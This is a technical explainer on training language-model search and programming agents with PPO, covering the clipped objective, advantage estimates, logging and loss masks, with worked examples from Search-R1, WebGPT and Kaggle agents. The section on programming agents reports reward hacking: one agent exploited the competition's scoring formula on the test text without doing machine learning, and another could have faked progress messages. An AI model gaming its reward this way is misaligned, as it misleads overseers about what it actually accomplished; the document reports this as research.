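# Training language-model search agents with PPO: the clipped objective, advantage estimates and the limits of clipping

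## Search agents and learning from reward

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. Developers of language models later used it to fit chat models to human preferences, and then to train agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps, using tools and reading the results. A search agent's main tool is a search engine or, in a wider sense, any means of testing a candidate solution.

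An agent that learns from reward doesn't need examples of good queries. Its trainers need only a way to score finished attempts, which takes far less work than writing thousands of example searches by hand. This approach has two drawbacks. A single score at the end of a run has to guide changes to several hundred words, and the recorded runs go out of date as soon as training changes the model.

### A question that takes two searches

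Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used PPO to train a search agent from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight Alibaba model with seven billion parameters. In one run they print, the question asks where the company that distributed the rapper XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" is based. The model writes that it must find the company, then writes a query for the distributor. Software around the model detects the query's tags, stops generation, sends the query to a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the result to the model's context. The retrieved passage describes a mixtape called "Revenge", which Empire Distribution released in 2017. The model then writes a second query, "Empire Distribution location". The next passage gives the company's headquarters as San Francisco, and the model answers "San Francisco, California".

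A short piece of code then compares the answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the agent was not penalized when its first passage was about the mixtape rather than the single, and a lucky guess would have earned the same 1. Exact matching can also reject a correct answer. On a question about the band Weezer's first album, the model read that the album is self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer" and scored 0 because the reference answer was the nickname. The agent still learned from this crude reward. After training, it averaged 0.431 on exact match across seven question-answering datasets, compared with 0.304 for an untrained model of the same size that received retrieved passages along with the question.

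"Search" can mean either looking up facts or trying out candidate solutions, as when a programming agent writes a function, runs the tests, reads the error messages and writes another version. The algorithm is the same for both, but in the programming case test output replaces the retrieved passages, and a pass or fail replaces the string comparison. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a text game as its example, in which the agent types "go south" and reads that it is now in front of a garden.

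### States, actions and turns

In reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the state, which here is everything in the model's context. An observation is text that comes back from outside the model, such as a retrieved passage. A turn is one stretch of model output ending in an action, such as a query. The trajectory is the record of the whole attempt, including the model's tokens, the observations and the rewards, and the "Revenge" trajectory has three turns.

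| Turn | State at the start | What the model writes | Observation that follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | reasoning, then a query for the distributor | passage naming Empire Distribution | 0 |
| 2 | the question, turn 1, first passage | reasoning, then "Empire Distribution location" | passage naming San Francisco | 0 |
| 3 | all of the above, second passage | reasoning, then the answer | none; the run ends | 1 |

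The full state of the world includes much that the model never sees, such as the rest of the Wikipedia index. *AgentRL* (2025) therefore splits the state into an environment part and a text part. The model can base its actions only on the text, so in practice the text serves as the state.

*SeeUPO* (2026) describes the two usual ways to define an action: as a single token or as a whole turn. If each token is an action, the second query takes several actions. Each one adds a token to the state, and when the turn ends, a passage that the model could not have known in advance is added too. If each turn is an action, the run consists of three actions, and the state changes only when a new turn begins.

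Both descriptions fit the same run, and their probabilities agree because the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a query had three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, the model would produce it with probability 0.504. PPO for language models usually works token by token, while the search engine responds only to complete queries and the reward arrives only at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore assigns the whole reward to the last token of the last turn and zero to every earlier token. We write r_t for the reward at token t. The remaining problem is to work out which turn earned the reward and which tokens within that turn did, which the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls "doubly hierarchical".

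The problem did not arise in this form when chat models were trained on human preferences. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) formalises that older setting as episodes of one prompt and one response, with no outside intervention.

### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over all trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. The reward for a given trajectory is fixed, so training can raise this average only by changing how likely each trajectory is.

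The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the update from this observation. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of drawing the question, of the model's own tokens and of the search engine's replies. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the terms for the model's own tokens depend on its parameters, so the other terms drop out of the gradient (the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest). The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the expected reward is an average over trajectories, which trainers can estimate by sampling. They run the agent many times, multiply each run's reward by the gradient of the log-probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote, and average the results.

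Nothing in this procedure requires differentiating through the search engine, which is impossible and which Jin and colleagues name as an obstacle to ordinary gradient training. In its usual form the policy gradient reads

g = E[ Σ_t A_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

where π is the policy, a_t the token written in state s_t, ∇ the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and E the average over trajectories that π itself produced. A_t is the advantage: how much better the action turned out, or is expected to turn out, than the policy's average from the same state. In words, raise the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, and lower it where the advantage is negative.

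The derivation gives the total reward where the formula has the advantage A_t. Both give the same gradient on average, but the advantage gives a much less noisy estimate. Suppose that at the first turn the agent chooses evenly between two queries, one that leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and one that does so 70% of the time. If the raw reward is the weight, every success raises the probability of the query that preceded it, even if it was the worse one. The better query gains probability overall only because it succeeds somewhat more often, and the gradient from a small batch can easily favor the worse query by chance.

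Subtracting a baseline, the average success rate of 0.8, makes a success count for +0.2 and a failure for −0.8. The two queries have advantages of +0.1 and −0.1. If one parameter sets the log-odds between them, the expected update is 0.05 with or without the baseline, but the baseline reduces the variance of a single run's update from about 0.20 to about 0.04.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the average gradient, as Santana (2025) shows in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. Averaged over all possible actions, the baseline contributes its value times the gradient of the sum of the action probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The argument holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action. The average reward used as the baseline has to be estimated, either by a second model, the critic, or from several attempts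 at the same question.

### Why the data go stale

The formula averages over trajectories from the current policy. After one update, the policy has changed slightly, and the saved trajectories come from the previous policy. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) distinguishes the behaviour policy, which generated the data, from the target policy, which training is meant to improve. Data are on-policy when the two policies are the same and off-policy when they differ. Below, μ denotes the behaviour policy.

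Strict on-policy training would discard every batch after one update, which is wasteful because the model has to generate hundreds of tokens one after another in each run and wait for the search engine in between. Trainers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on a batch, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so they are working off-policy from the second step onwards. Schulman and colleagues wrote that repeating the plain policy-gradient step on old data "often leads to destructively large policy updates".

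Importance weighting corrects for part of the mismatch. It is a general statistical device for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another: multiply each sample by its probability under the first and divide by its probability under the second. For a logged token the weight is the probability ratio

ρ_t = π(a_t | s_t) / μ(a_t | s_t)

which equals 1 before the first update on a batch and drifts away from 1 afterwards. (The 2017 paper writes the ratio as r_t, a letter that usually denotes the reward.) As an illustration, take the moment when the agent begins its second query, and pretend that the vocabulary holds only three tokens. The success rates in the last column are invented.

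| First token of the query | μ | π after an update | ρ | Success rate after this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Empire" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.9 |
| "XXXTentacion" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| "distributor" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The logged runs succeed 64% of the time. Weighting each run by its ratio gives 75%, without any new runs. This is exactly the success rate the updated policy would have if it chose this token by its new probabilities and everything afterwards went as before.

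Correcting for a whole trajectory would mean multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and the product can become very large. A ratio of only 1.01 at each of 500 tokens, the response limit in Jin and colleagues' experiments, multiplies to about 145, so a few trajectories would dominate the batch. PPO instead weights each token by its own ratio. This ignores the fact that a changed policy will also reach different states, and the resulting error stays small only while the old and new policies stay close.

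### Two measures of distance

There are two standard measures of how close two probability distributions are. One, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. In the three-token example, the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the total variation is 0.2. This is the total probability the update moved to "Empire", 0.1 from each of the two less likely tokens.

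Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. Averaged over tokens that the updated policy would draw, it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. Unlike total variation, KL divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. Inverting the ratio and averaging over tokens that the behaviour policy would draw gives about 0.092. Santana uses the same six numbers in a weather forecast example.

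The square of the total variation never exceeds the KL divergence. Here the square is 0.04, below both KL values. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) used this inequality to turn a guarantee stated in total variation into one stated in KL.

### From robot control to language models

PPO is the third step in a line of methods. The basic policy gradient goes back to REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It gives a direction for changing the parameters but not a step size. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), introduced in 2015, limits the step by maximising the advantages weighted by their probability ratios while capping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. TRPO trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk with little tuning, but it was awkward to use because each update required approximately solving a constrained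 optimisation problem. It also did not fit networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or share parameters between the policy and the critic.

The 2017 paper kept the ratio but dropped the constraint. PPO instead clips the ratio inside the objective, so moving a token's probability beyond a set range in the favoured direction brings no further gain, and ordinary gradient ascent can maximise the objective. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at its best setting averaged 0.82. Using the ratio without a clip or penalty averaged −0.39, which was negative because of a very low score on one task, a running "half cheetah".

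Language-model developers adopted PPO for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, attributes PPO's dominance in the early large systems to its ability to use a learned reward while keeping the policy from drifting too far. Precedent probably helped too. According to the 2025 textbook of the same name, ChatGPT was widely known to use a variant of PPO, and many early projects built on it.

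PPO requires considerable computing resources in RLHF because it uses four models: the policy, the reward model, the critic and a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting policy, and a penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. A search agent doesn't need the reward model if its reward is computed by string comparison. Jin and colleagues kept the other three models in their PPO runs.

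## From a search run to a training batch

A PPO training step starts with a batch of finished runs. Jin and colleagues collected 512 runs per batch and trained for 500 steps, or about 256,000 runs in total. They updated the model on 256 runs at a time, so the second half of each batch was already slightly off-policy when the model was trained on it. The trainer computes probability ratios and advantages from a log of these runs, so the log must contain everything needed for both.

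### How the software produces a run

Each run opens with a fixed instruction to reason inside one pair of tags, write any query inside a second pair and give the final answer inside a third. The instruction allows as many searches as the model wants, and leaves it to training to teach when to search and how to break up a question. The software then runs this loop:

1. Set the action counter to zero and give the model the instruction and the question.
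2. Let the model write, token by token, until it closes a query, closes an answer or ends its text.
3. If the new text contains a query, send it to the search engine and append the top three passages, inside tags of their own.
4. If it contains an answer, end the run.
5. If it contains neither, append the sentence "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
6. Add one to the counter and return to step 2, unless the counter has reached the limit of four.

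The "Revenge" run used three of the four allowed actions. Jin and colleagues also print a run that used all four. The question was where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. The model's first search identified Britney Spears, and its second found that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb's location, although the passage had already given the state, and answered with its last action. The extra search did not lower its reward, but if the model had needed one more query, it would have run out of actions and scored 0.

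### What the log holds

For each token, the log needs five items.

| Item | What the trainer does with it | What happens if it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | looks up the current policy's probability for the same token | the update concerns tokens the model never chose |
| Log-probability when sampled | divides by this probability to get the ratio | the trainer cannot tell how far the policy has moved |
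| Loss mask | leaves out text the model did not write | the model learns to predict search results |
| Critic value | subtracts it as a baseline | updates become noisier, or credit cancels out |
| Reward | computes the advantage | good queries go unrewarded |

*Polar* (2026), which describes a system for collecting runs from existing agent software, adds the full prompt and the origin of each run to this list. The origin helps with failures the model did not cause. If the search engine breaks down and the log records only a 0, training will make the queries in that run less likely, even if they were good.

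Most vocabularies allow the same text to be split into tokens in several ways, so the text of a run is not enough to recover its tokens. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) give the example of "The", which is a single token in Qwen2.5's vocabulary but can also be formed from the tokens "T" and "he". If the model writes those two tokens and the log keeps only the text, the trainer will encode the text as the single token and adjust the probability of a token the model did not write. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, describes such an update as one made "with respect to a trajectory that never occurred".

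Agent software makes this error more likely because it usually exchanges text messages with the model. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that the software may parse a query and write it out again with different spacing or punctuation. *ProRL Agent* (2026) addresses this by recording token numbers and log-probabilities during generation and passing them on unchanged. Only new text, such as a retrieved passage, then needs encoding.

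To measure how much a mismatch matters, Dong and Qin computed two updates from the same runs, one with the original tokens and one with some tokens split in two. On a small Qwen model learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 changed the update 0.556 times as much as switching to a different batch did. The shifts tended to point in the same direction from batch to batch, so they would not average out.

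Real re-encoding did far less damage, changing at most 0.08% of the tokens when Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded actual runs. They also trained models with a tenth of the tokens split. The models trained on the original tokens finished with higher accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs, but the 95% interval for the average difference included zero. The experiments used arithmetic and school mathematics problems, with no queries for software to rewrite, so re-encoding could change a larger share of tokens in search agents. Storing the token numbers avoids the problem and takes few resources.

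**Log-probability.** In the earlier three-token example, the model gave "Empire" a probability of 0.5 when it wrote the query and 0.7 after an update, for a ratio of 1.4. If the log doesn't include the 0.5 and the trainer recomputes it with the updated model, it divides 0.7 by 0.7 and gets 1. The ratio then shows no change in the policy, so clipping has no effect. The trainer can avoid this by recomputing the probabilities before the first update, although the generating and training software may still compute slightly different values.

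*T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work in a computer terminal, stores a log-probability of 0 for every token the model did not write. This value is a placeholder, since a log-probability of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1, and it is safe only while the mask is in place. Without the mask, a retrieved word to which the policy gives a probability of 0.02 would enter the objective with a ratio of 0.02.

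**Critic value.** In Jin and colleagues' settings, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, apart from a small penalty for diverging from the reference model. If every stored prediction were 0, the updates would have no baseline, so they would be noisier but still correct on average.

Shifting the predictions by one position does more harm. In the three-token example, a perfect critic predicts 0.64 before the model chooses the first word of its query, and 0.9 after it writes "Empire". Runs with "Empire" succeed 90% of the time, so the word's average advantage should be 0.9 − 0.64 = 0.26. If the logged prediction comes from one position later, the average is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The same happens with the other two words. Training would continue without an error message, but the model would learn nothing about which word to choose.

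### The loss mask and its test

The loss mask m_t is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for all others. If L_t is the contribution of token t to the PPO objective, the trainer maximises

E[ Σ_t m_t L_t / Σ_t m_t ]

which is the average over the model's own tokens. The mask doesn't hide anything from the model. Retrieved passages stay in its context and influence everything it writes afterwards.

Without the mask, the trainer would treat the passages as the model's own actions. After a successful run, it would raise the probability of every word in the passage about San Francisco, and after a failed run it would lower the probability of every retrieved word. These updates would alter the parameters the model uses to write queries, without changing what the search engine returns. Jin and colleagues allowed up to 500 tokens of retrieved text, as many as they allowed for a response, so the unwanted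 updates could make up a large part of the total. The "Let me rethink" sentence needs masking too, because the software wrote it.

Jin and colleagues used PPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5 base model, with and without the mask. The table shows the average exact-match scores over the same seven datasets as before, alongside those for plain retrieval without training.

| Model | PPO with mask | PPO without mask | Retrieval without training |
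|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.304 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.303 | 0.262 | 0.270 |

On the 7B model, the mask helped on all seven datasets. On the 3B model, training without the mask left the agent slightly worse than plain retrieval with no training. But the unmasked 3B agent scored higher than the masked one on two of the harder datasets, Musique (0.053 against 0.049) and Bamboogle (0.104 against 0.088). Jin and colleagues give one score per condition and no spread between runs, so gaps this small may be due to chance. The 7B result is stronger evidence about the mask's effect.

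### What the exact-match reward taught

The trained 7B agent's lead over plain retrieval was largest on questions that take several searches. It scored 0.196 against 0.058 on Musique, 0.432 against 0.208 on Bamboogle, and 0.638 against 0.585 on TriviaQA, where one search is often enough. None of the training questions came from these three datasets. Reinforcement learning on the same questions without a search engine reached 0.276, so the gain required both training and search. A 14B model gained more, scoring 0.479 against 0.281.

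Part of the gain came from learning how to phrase an answer, because exact match gives a full sentence 0 even when it contains the right name. *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) graded several systems more leniently, accepting any response that contained the reference answer or that a language model judged correct. The table shows the 7B models' averages on six of the seven datasets.

| System | Exact match | Lenient grading |
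|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues' trained agent | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Retrieval without training | 13.9% | 48.5% |

The exact-match scores overstate how much better the agent became at finding information, since most of its lead over plain retrieval disappears under lenient grading. With that grading, plain retrieval scored higher on the three datasets of mostly single-search questions, while the trained agent kept a clear lead on the other three (28.5% against 13.0% on Musique). Plain retrieval's 13.9% is probably also low because the prompt encouraged long answers. Jin and colleagues' own scores for plain retrieval average about 32% on the same six datasets.

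Jiang and colleagues used PPO to train only the searcher, and a frozen model wrote the answers. The reward was the frozen model's accuracy with the searcher's documents minus its accuracy with plain retrieval. The searcher was trained on 2,400 questions instead of about 170,000. With Claude 3 Haiku writing the answers, accuracy under lenient grading was 58.9% with the searcher's documents, 57.8% with documents found by Jin and colleagues' agent, and 51.1% with plain retrieval.

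Another option is to add to the exact-match reward. Jin and colleagues gave no reward for using the tags correctly, because they found the trained model already followed the format. In *PROGRESS*, Paul, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) added a format reward when training the 3B model with PPO, and the average over six datasets was 38.94%, compared with 33.90% for exact match alone. The format reward may not account for the whole gap, because the lower figure matches Jin and colleagues' published scores and the new runs lasted 600 steps instead of 500. Adding a reward for covering the queries that a larger model had labelled essential brought the average to 39.72%.

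The agent also learns to run long searches only if its training questions require them. Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a search agent needed an average of only 1.3 searches per question on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA. They generated questions intended to require three to seven searches and trained a 7B model on them in the same framework. The model scored 32.3% on FRAMES, a separate benchmark of complex questions, compared with 26.2% for the same model trained on the original data.

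### WebGPT: PPO against imitation and choosing the best answer

OpenAI had earlier trained a search agent, *WebGPT*, with PPO (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters to use a text-based browser to answer open-ended questions from a Reddit forum. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages to support its answer. Before each action it received a fresh summary of the browser's state, whereas Jin and colleagues' agent reads a growing transcript.

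Open-ended questions have no short reference answer to match, so people had to supply the training signal. They recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of answering questions with the browser and compared about 21,500 pairs of model answers. Nakano and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the demonstrations, then trained a reward model on the comparisons. PPO maximised the reward model's score, minus a penalty at each token for diverging from the imitation model.

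Browsing was slow, and a PPO iteration took several hours. To get more from each search run, Nakano and colleagues had the model write 15 additional answers from the same quotations, which roughly doubled what it learned from a given amount of data. They trained on each batch only once, and clipping affected about 1–2% of tokens.

In 58% of comparisons, human judges preferred the 175B PPO model's answers to the imitation model's. A simpler method did better. It sampled 64 answers from the imitation model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, which judges preferred to a single imitation answer 68% of the time. Combining PPO with this selection added little, and the final WebGPT models did not use PPO.

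Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the agent can visit many more websites and choose with hindsight. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation models, so PPO may have found more ways to earn high scores for poor answers. PPO also makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves less to choose from. But PPO needed only one attempt per question, so it helped most when computing power for answering was limited.

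### Searching through programs

PPO can also train an agent to search for a good program instead of a fact. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) used it to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B for each of 12 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. In each attempt, the model writes a plan and a program that trains a predictor, and the software runs the program and grades its predictions. Half of the prompts ask for a solution from scratch. The other half include an earlier program and its output and ask for an improvement, so the search continues from one attempt to the next.

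Each attempt takes a lot of computation because the program has to train its own model. Training one agent took one to three days on eight A100 GPUs. The reward includes partial credit. A program that fails gets −10 plus 0.1 for each stage it completes, such as loading the data or building a model, while a working program gets its competition score, usually between −1 and 1. A program that crashes after importing its libraries and loading the data therefore earns −9.8. This lets the agent learn from partial progress before it produces a working program.

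A frozen copy of the original model adds print statements to the program to detect the stages. Yang and colleagues didn't give this job to the agent because it could have printed the messages without doing the work. An agent could also exploit the competition score. On a task that required picking out phrases from tweets, one agent trained without partial credit used no machine learning. Instead, it coded the scoring formula and searched the test text for the phrase that scored best.

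Unequal running times caused another problem, because the trainer updated the model as results came in and quick programs finished first. On one task, the agent settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored higher. Yang and colleagues estimate that the number of samples an action supplies in a fixed period is proportional to its probability divided by its running time. A one-minute program would then supply ten times as many samples as an equally likely ten-minute program. This estimate overstates the effect if each machine finishes one program before starting the next, but slow programs are also more likely to hit the time limit.

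Their correction multiplies each attempt's gradient by its running time relative to the batch average, so the log must also record each attempt's duration. With this weighting, the agent found slower but better methods, such as gradient boosting, although its average running time still fell during training.

The trained 3B agents beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model used with prompting alone, by an average of 22%. They scored higher on nine of the twelve tasks, including one where Claude produced no valid submission. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model. Yang and colleagues also chose only tasks on which the untrained 3B model could already produce a valid solution, so the result applies to improving solutions that a small model can already reach.

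In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Tian and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with PPO on a reward that penalizes running time, r − cδ, where δ is the program's running time and c is the reward per second that good earlier attempts achieved. A program that crashes on its first line uses almost no time, so this formula alone would favor fast failures over slow successes. Tian and Yang therefore count every failed program as having used the full time limit and give it a reward of −10.

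On a task that involved identifying authors, their agent's program reached an error of 0.469 in 5 seconds, while a program from ordinary training reached 0.727 in 13 seconds. They dropped the best and worst of 22 tasks, and on the remaining 20 their method scored 19.2% higher on average than ordinary training within the same total running time. That comparison suits a method built to save time, but we can't tell from it which agent would find the better program with unlimited time.

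## The clipped objective, step by step

Once the log is complete, the trainer computes the following quantity for every token the model wrote:

L_t = min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t )

It averages L_t over those tokens, using the loss mask to skip the rest, and gradient ascent changes the model's parameters to raise the average. Schulman and colleagues suggested 0.2 for the clip range ε. With that value, clip(ρ_t, 0.8, 1.2) equals the probability ratio ρ_t when the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the nearer limit otherwise.

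The term ρ_t A_t is the advantage multiplied by its importance weight. If the objective used only this term, training could keep raising it by making a token with positive advantage more probable, long after the logged runs had stopped representing the new policy well. For such a token, the clipped term stops growing at 1.2 A_t. The objective takes the smaller of the two terms, so it never exceeds ρ_t A_t.

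In the earlier three-token example, an update moved the agent towards beginning its query with "Empire" and raised the expected success rate from 64% to 75%. Each token's advantage is its success rate minus 0.64, which gives +0.26 for "Empire", −0.14 for "XXXTentacion" and −0.44 for "distributor". Weighted by the ratios 1.40, 0.67 and 0.50, the advantages average 0.11, which equals the gain in expected success rate. Clipping changes the ratios to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8, which lowers the average to 0.052. All three ratios have now passed their clipping limits, so further training on this batch gets no gradient from this choice of word.

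### The four cases

A ratio can rise above or fall below the range, and the advantage can be positive or negative. The table uses ε = 0.2 and advantages of +1 and −1.

| Advantage | Ratio | ρA | clip(ρ)A | Objective (the smaller) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises the token's probability |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers the token's probability |
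| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

A good token whose probability has already risen by 50% contributes a constant 1.2. A constant has no gradient, so the token stops influencing the update. The same happens to a bad token whose probability has already halved. Clipping therefore takes effect only when training has already moved a token's probability in the favoured direction.

In the other two rows, the token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. This happens because all tokens share the model's parameters, so a step that improves one search can make a good query in another search less likely. In these cases the minimum is the unclipped term, and its gradient pushes the probability back.

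Clipping without the minimum would lose this correction. The four values would all be constants (1.2, 0.8, −1.2 and −0.8), so a good token whose probability had halved would stay at that probability unless updates from other tokens happened to raise it. Wang, He and colleagues (2020) tried this version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

The correction weakens as a good token's ratio falls and strengthens as a bad token's ratio rises, because the gradient of ρ_t A_t is ρ_t A_t times the gradient of the log-probability. The correction therefore has a weight of 0.5 for the good token that became less likely and 1.5 for the bad token that became more likely.

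### Clipping as a mask

The same rule is simpler to write as two cases, because only one of the two limits applies to each token, depending on the sign of its advantage. L_t equals A_t min(ρ_t, 1+ε) when the advantage is positive and A_t max(ρ_t, 1−ε) when it is negative (*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, 2025).

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, go a step further and write clipping as a mask M_t on the plain weighted gradient:

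- M_t = 0 if A_t > 0 and ρ_t > 1+ε
- M_t = 0 if A_t < 0 and ρ_t < 1−ε
- M_t = 1 otherwise

With the loss mask m_t from the log, the gradient that PPO follows is

g = E[ Σ_t m_t M_t ρ_t A_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) / Σ_t m_t ]

This is the policy gradient with an importance weight and two masks. The mask m_t removes text the model did not write, and M_t removes tokens whose probability ratio has already passed the clipping limit in the direction the update would push it. Clipping therefore stops a token's gradient from pushing its ratio further out of range, but does not pull the ratio back.

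The clip fraction is the share of the model's tokens with M_t = 0. Trainers watch it as a sign of how far the policy has moved on a batch. Code that counts every ratio outside the range will overstate it, because it also counts tokens that moved the wrong way and still have their full gradient. For the four cases above, such code would report 100% instead of 50%.

### The first step and the steps after it

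At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, the policy is still the one that generated the runs. Every ratio is 1, so no token is clipped and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that this step is identical to a step on the unclipped objective. Its size depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective, not on ε.

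A small example shows when clipping begins to affect training. Suppose the agent chooses between "Empire", with probability 0.5 and advantage +0.26, and a single alternative with advantage −0.26. One parameter sets the log-odds between them, and plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 updates it repeatedly on the same batch.

| Steps taken | Probability of "Empire" | Ratio for "Empire" | Ratio for the alternative |
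|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.532 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.565 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.596 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Clipping has no effect on the first four steps. The fourth step starts just inside the range, so it uses the full gradient and ends outside the range. The mask then sets the gradient to zero. With a learning rate of 4, the first step would take the ratio to 1.25 before clipping could have any effect.

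If a trainer takes one step per batch and then collects new runs, PPO's clipping has no effect at any value of ε. It matters only when the trainer takes several steps on one batch or when the runs come from an older policy. For Jin and colleagues, who took two steps per batch, clipping could act only on the second half. (Differences between the generating and training software can still move first-step ratios slightly off 1.)

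### The training loop

The clipped objective sits inside two nested loops. The outer one collects runs, and the inner one trains on them several times.

```
start with a policy π and a critic V
repeat:
    μ ← frozen copy of π                      # refresh the old policy
    run the agent with μ on a batch of questions
    log token numbers, log μ(a_t|s_t), masks m_t and rewards r_t
    compute an advantage A_t for each token the model wrote
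    repeat K times:                           # epochs
        shuffle the runs and split them into minibatches
        for each minibatch:
            ρ_t ← exp( log π(a_t|s_t) − log μ(a_t|s_t) )
            L_t ← min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t )
            J ← Σ m_t L_t / Σ m_t
            change π by one gradient step that raises J
            change V by one gradient step towards the returns
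```

An epoch is one pass through the batch, and a minibatch is the portion the trainer uses for a single gradient step. The trainer estimates the advantages before the first epoch, usually with the critic. The advantages and the logged probabilities then stay fixed throughout the inner loop, while the ratios change at every step because π changes.

Refreshing μ resets all the ratios to 1, so the clip range applies only to movement on one batch and doesn't limit the total. A token whose probability rises by 20% on each of ten batches ends up more than six times as likely as at the start.

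How much clipping affects training depends mostly on the number of gradient steps per batch. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced an earlier OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts and took four gradient steps on each batch, using the whole batch each time. *ClueFlow* (2026) trained search agents of 30 and 35 billion parameters with two passes over each batch and a narrower clip range. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for competition mathematics and divided a much larger batch into 16 portions.

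| Training run | Runs per batch | Runs per step | Epochs | Steps per batch | Clip range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | 512 | 512 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| *ClueFlow* | 20 or 100 | 20 or 100 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| *DAPO* | 8,192 | 512 | 1 | 16 | 0.2 down, 0.28 up |

Two runs that each make a single pass over their data can therefore differ greatly in how stale the data become. At the last of its 16 steps, the mathematics model was training on text from a policy 15 updates old, even though that portion of the batch had not yet been used for training.

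### Averaging over tokens or over trajectories

The pseudocode averages L_t over all the tokens in a minibatch. Jin and colleagues' formula instead averages within each run and then across runs. The two methods give the same result when all runs have the same length, but search runs rarely have the same length.

Suppose an agent attempts one question twice, succeeding with 100 tokens (reward 1) and failing with 900 (reward 0). With the average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

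| Averaging | Weight of the short success | Weight of the long failure | Weighted average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| over all tokens | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| over trajectories | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Averaging over tokens weights each trajectory by its length, so the update mainly makes the long search's actions less likely. Averaging over trajectories gives the two equal weight, but each token in the short success then counts nine times as much as a token in the long failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about training, describes two training runs that differ only in the line of code that does this averaging. One model drifts towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones.

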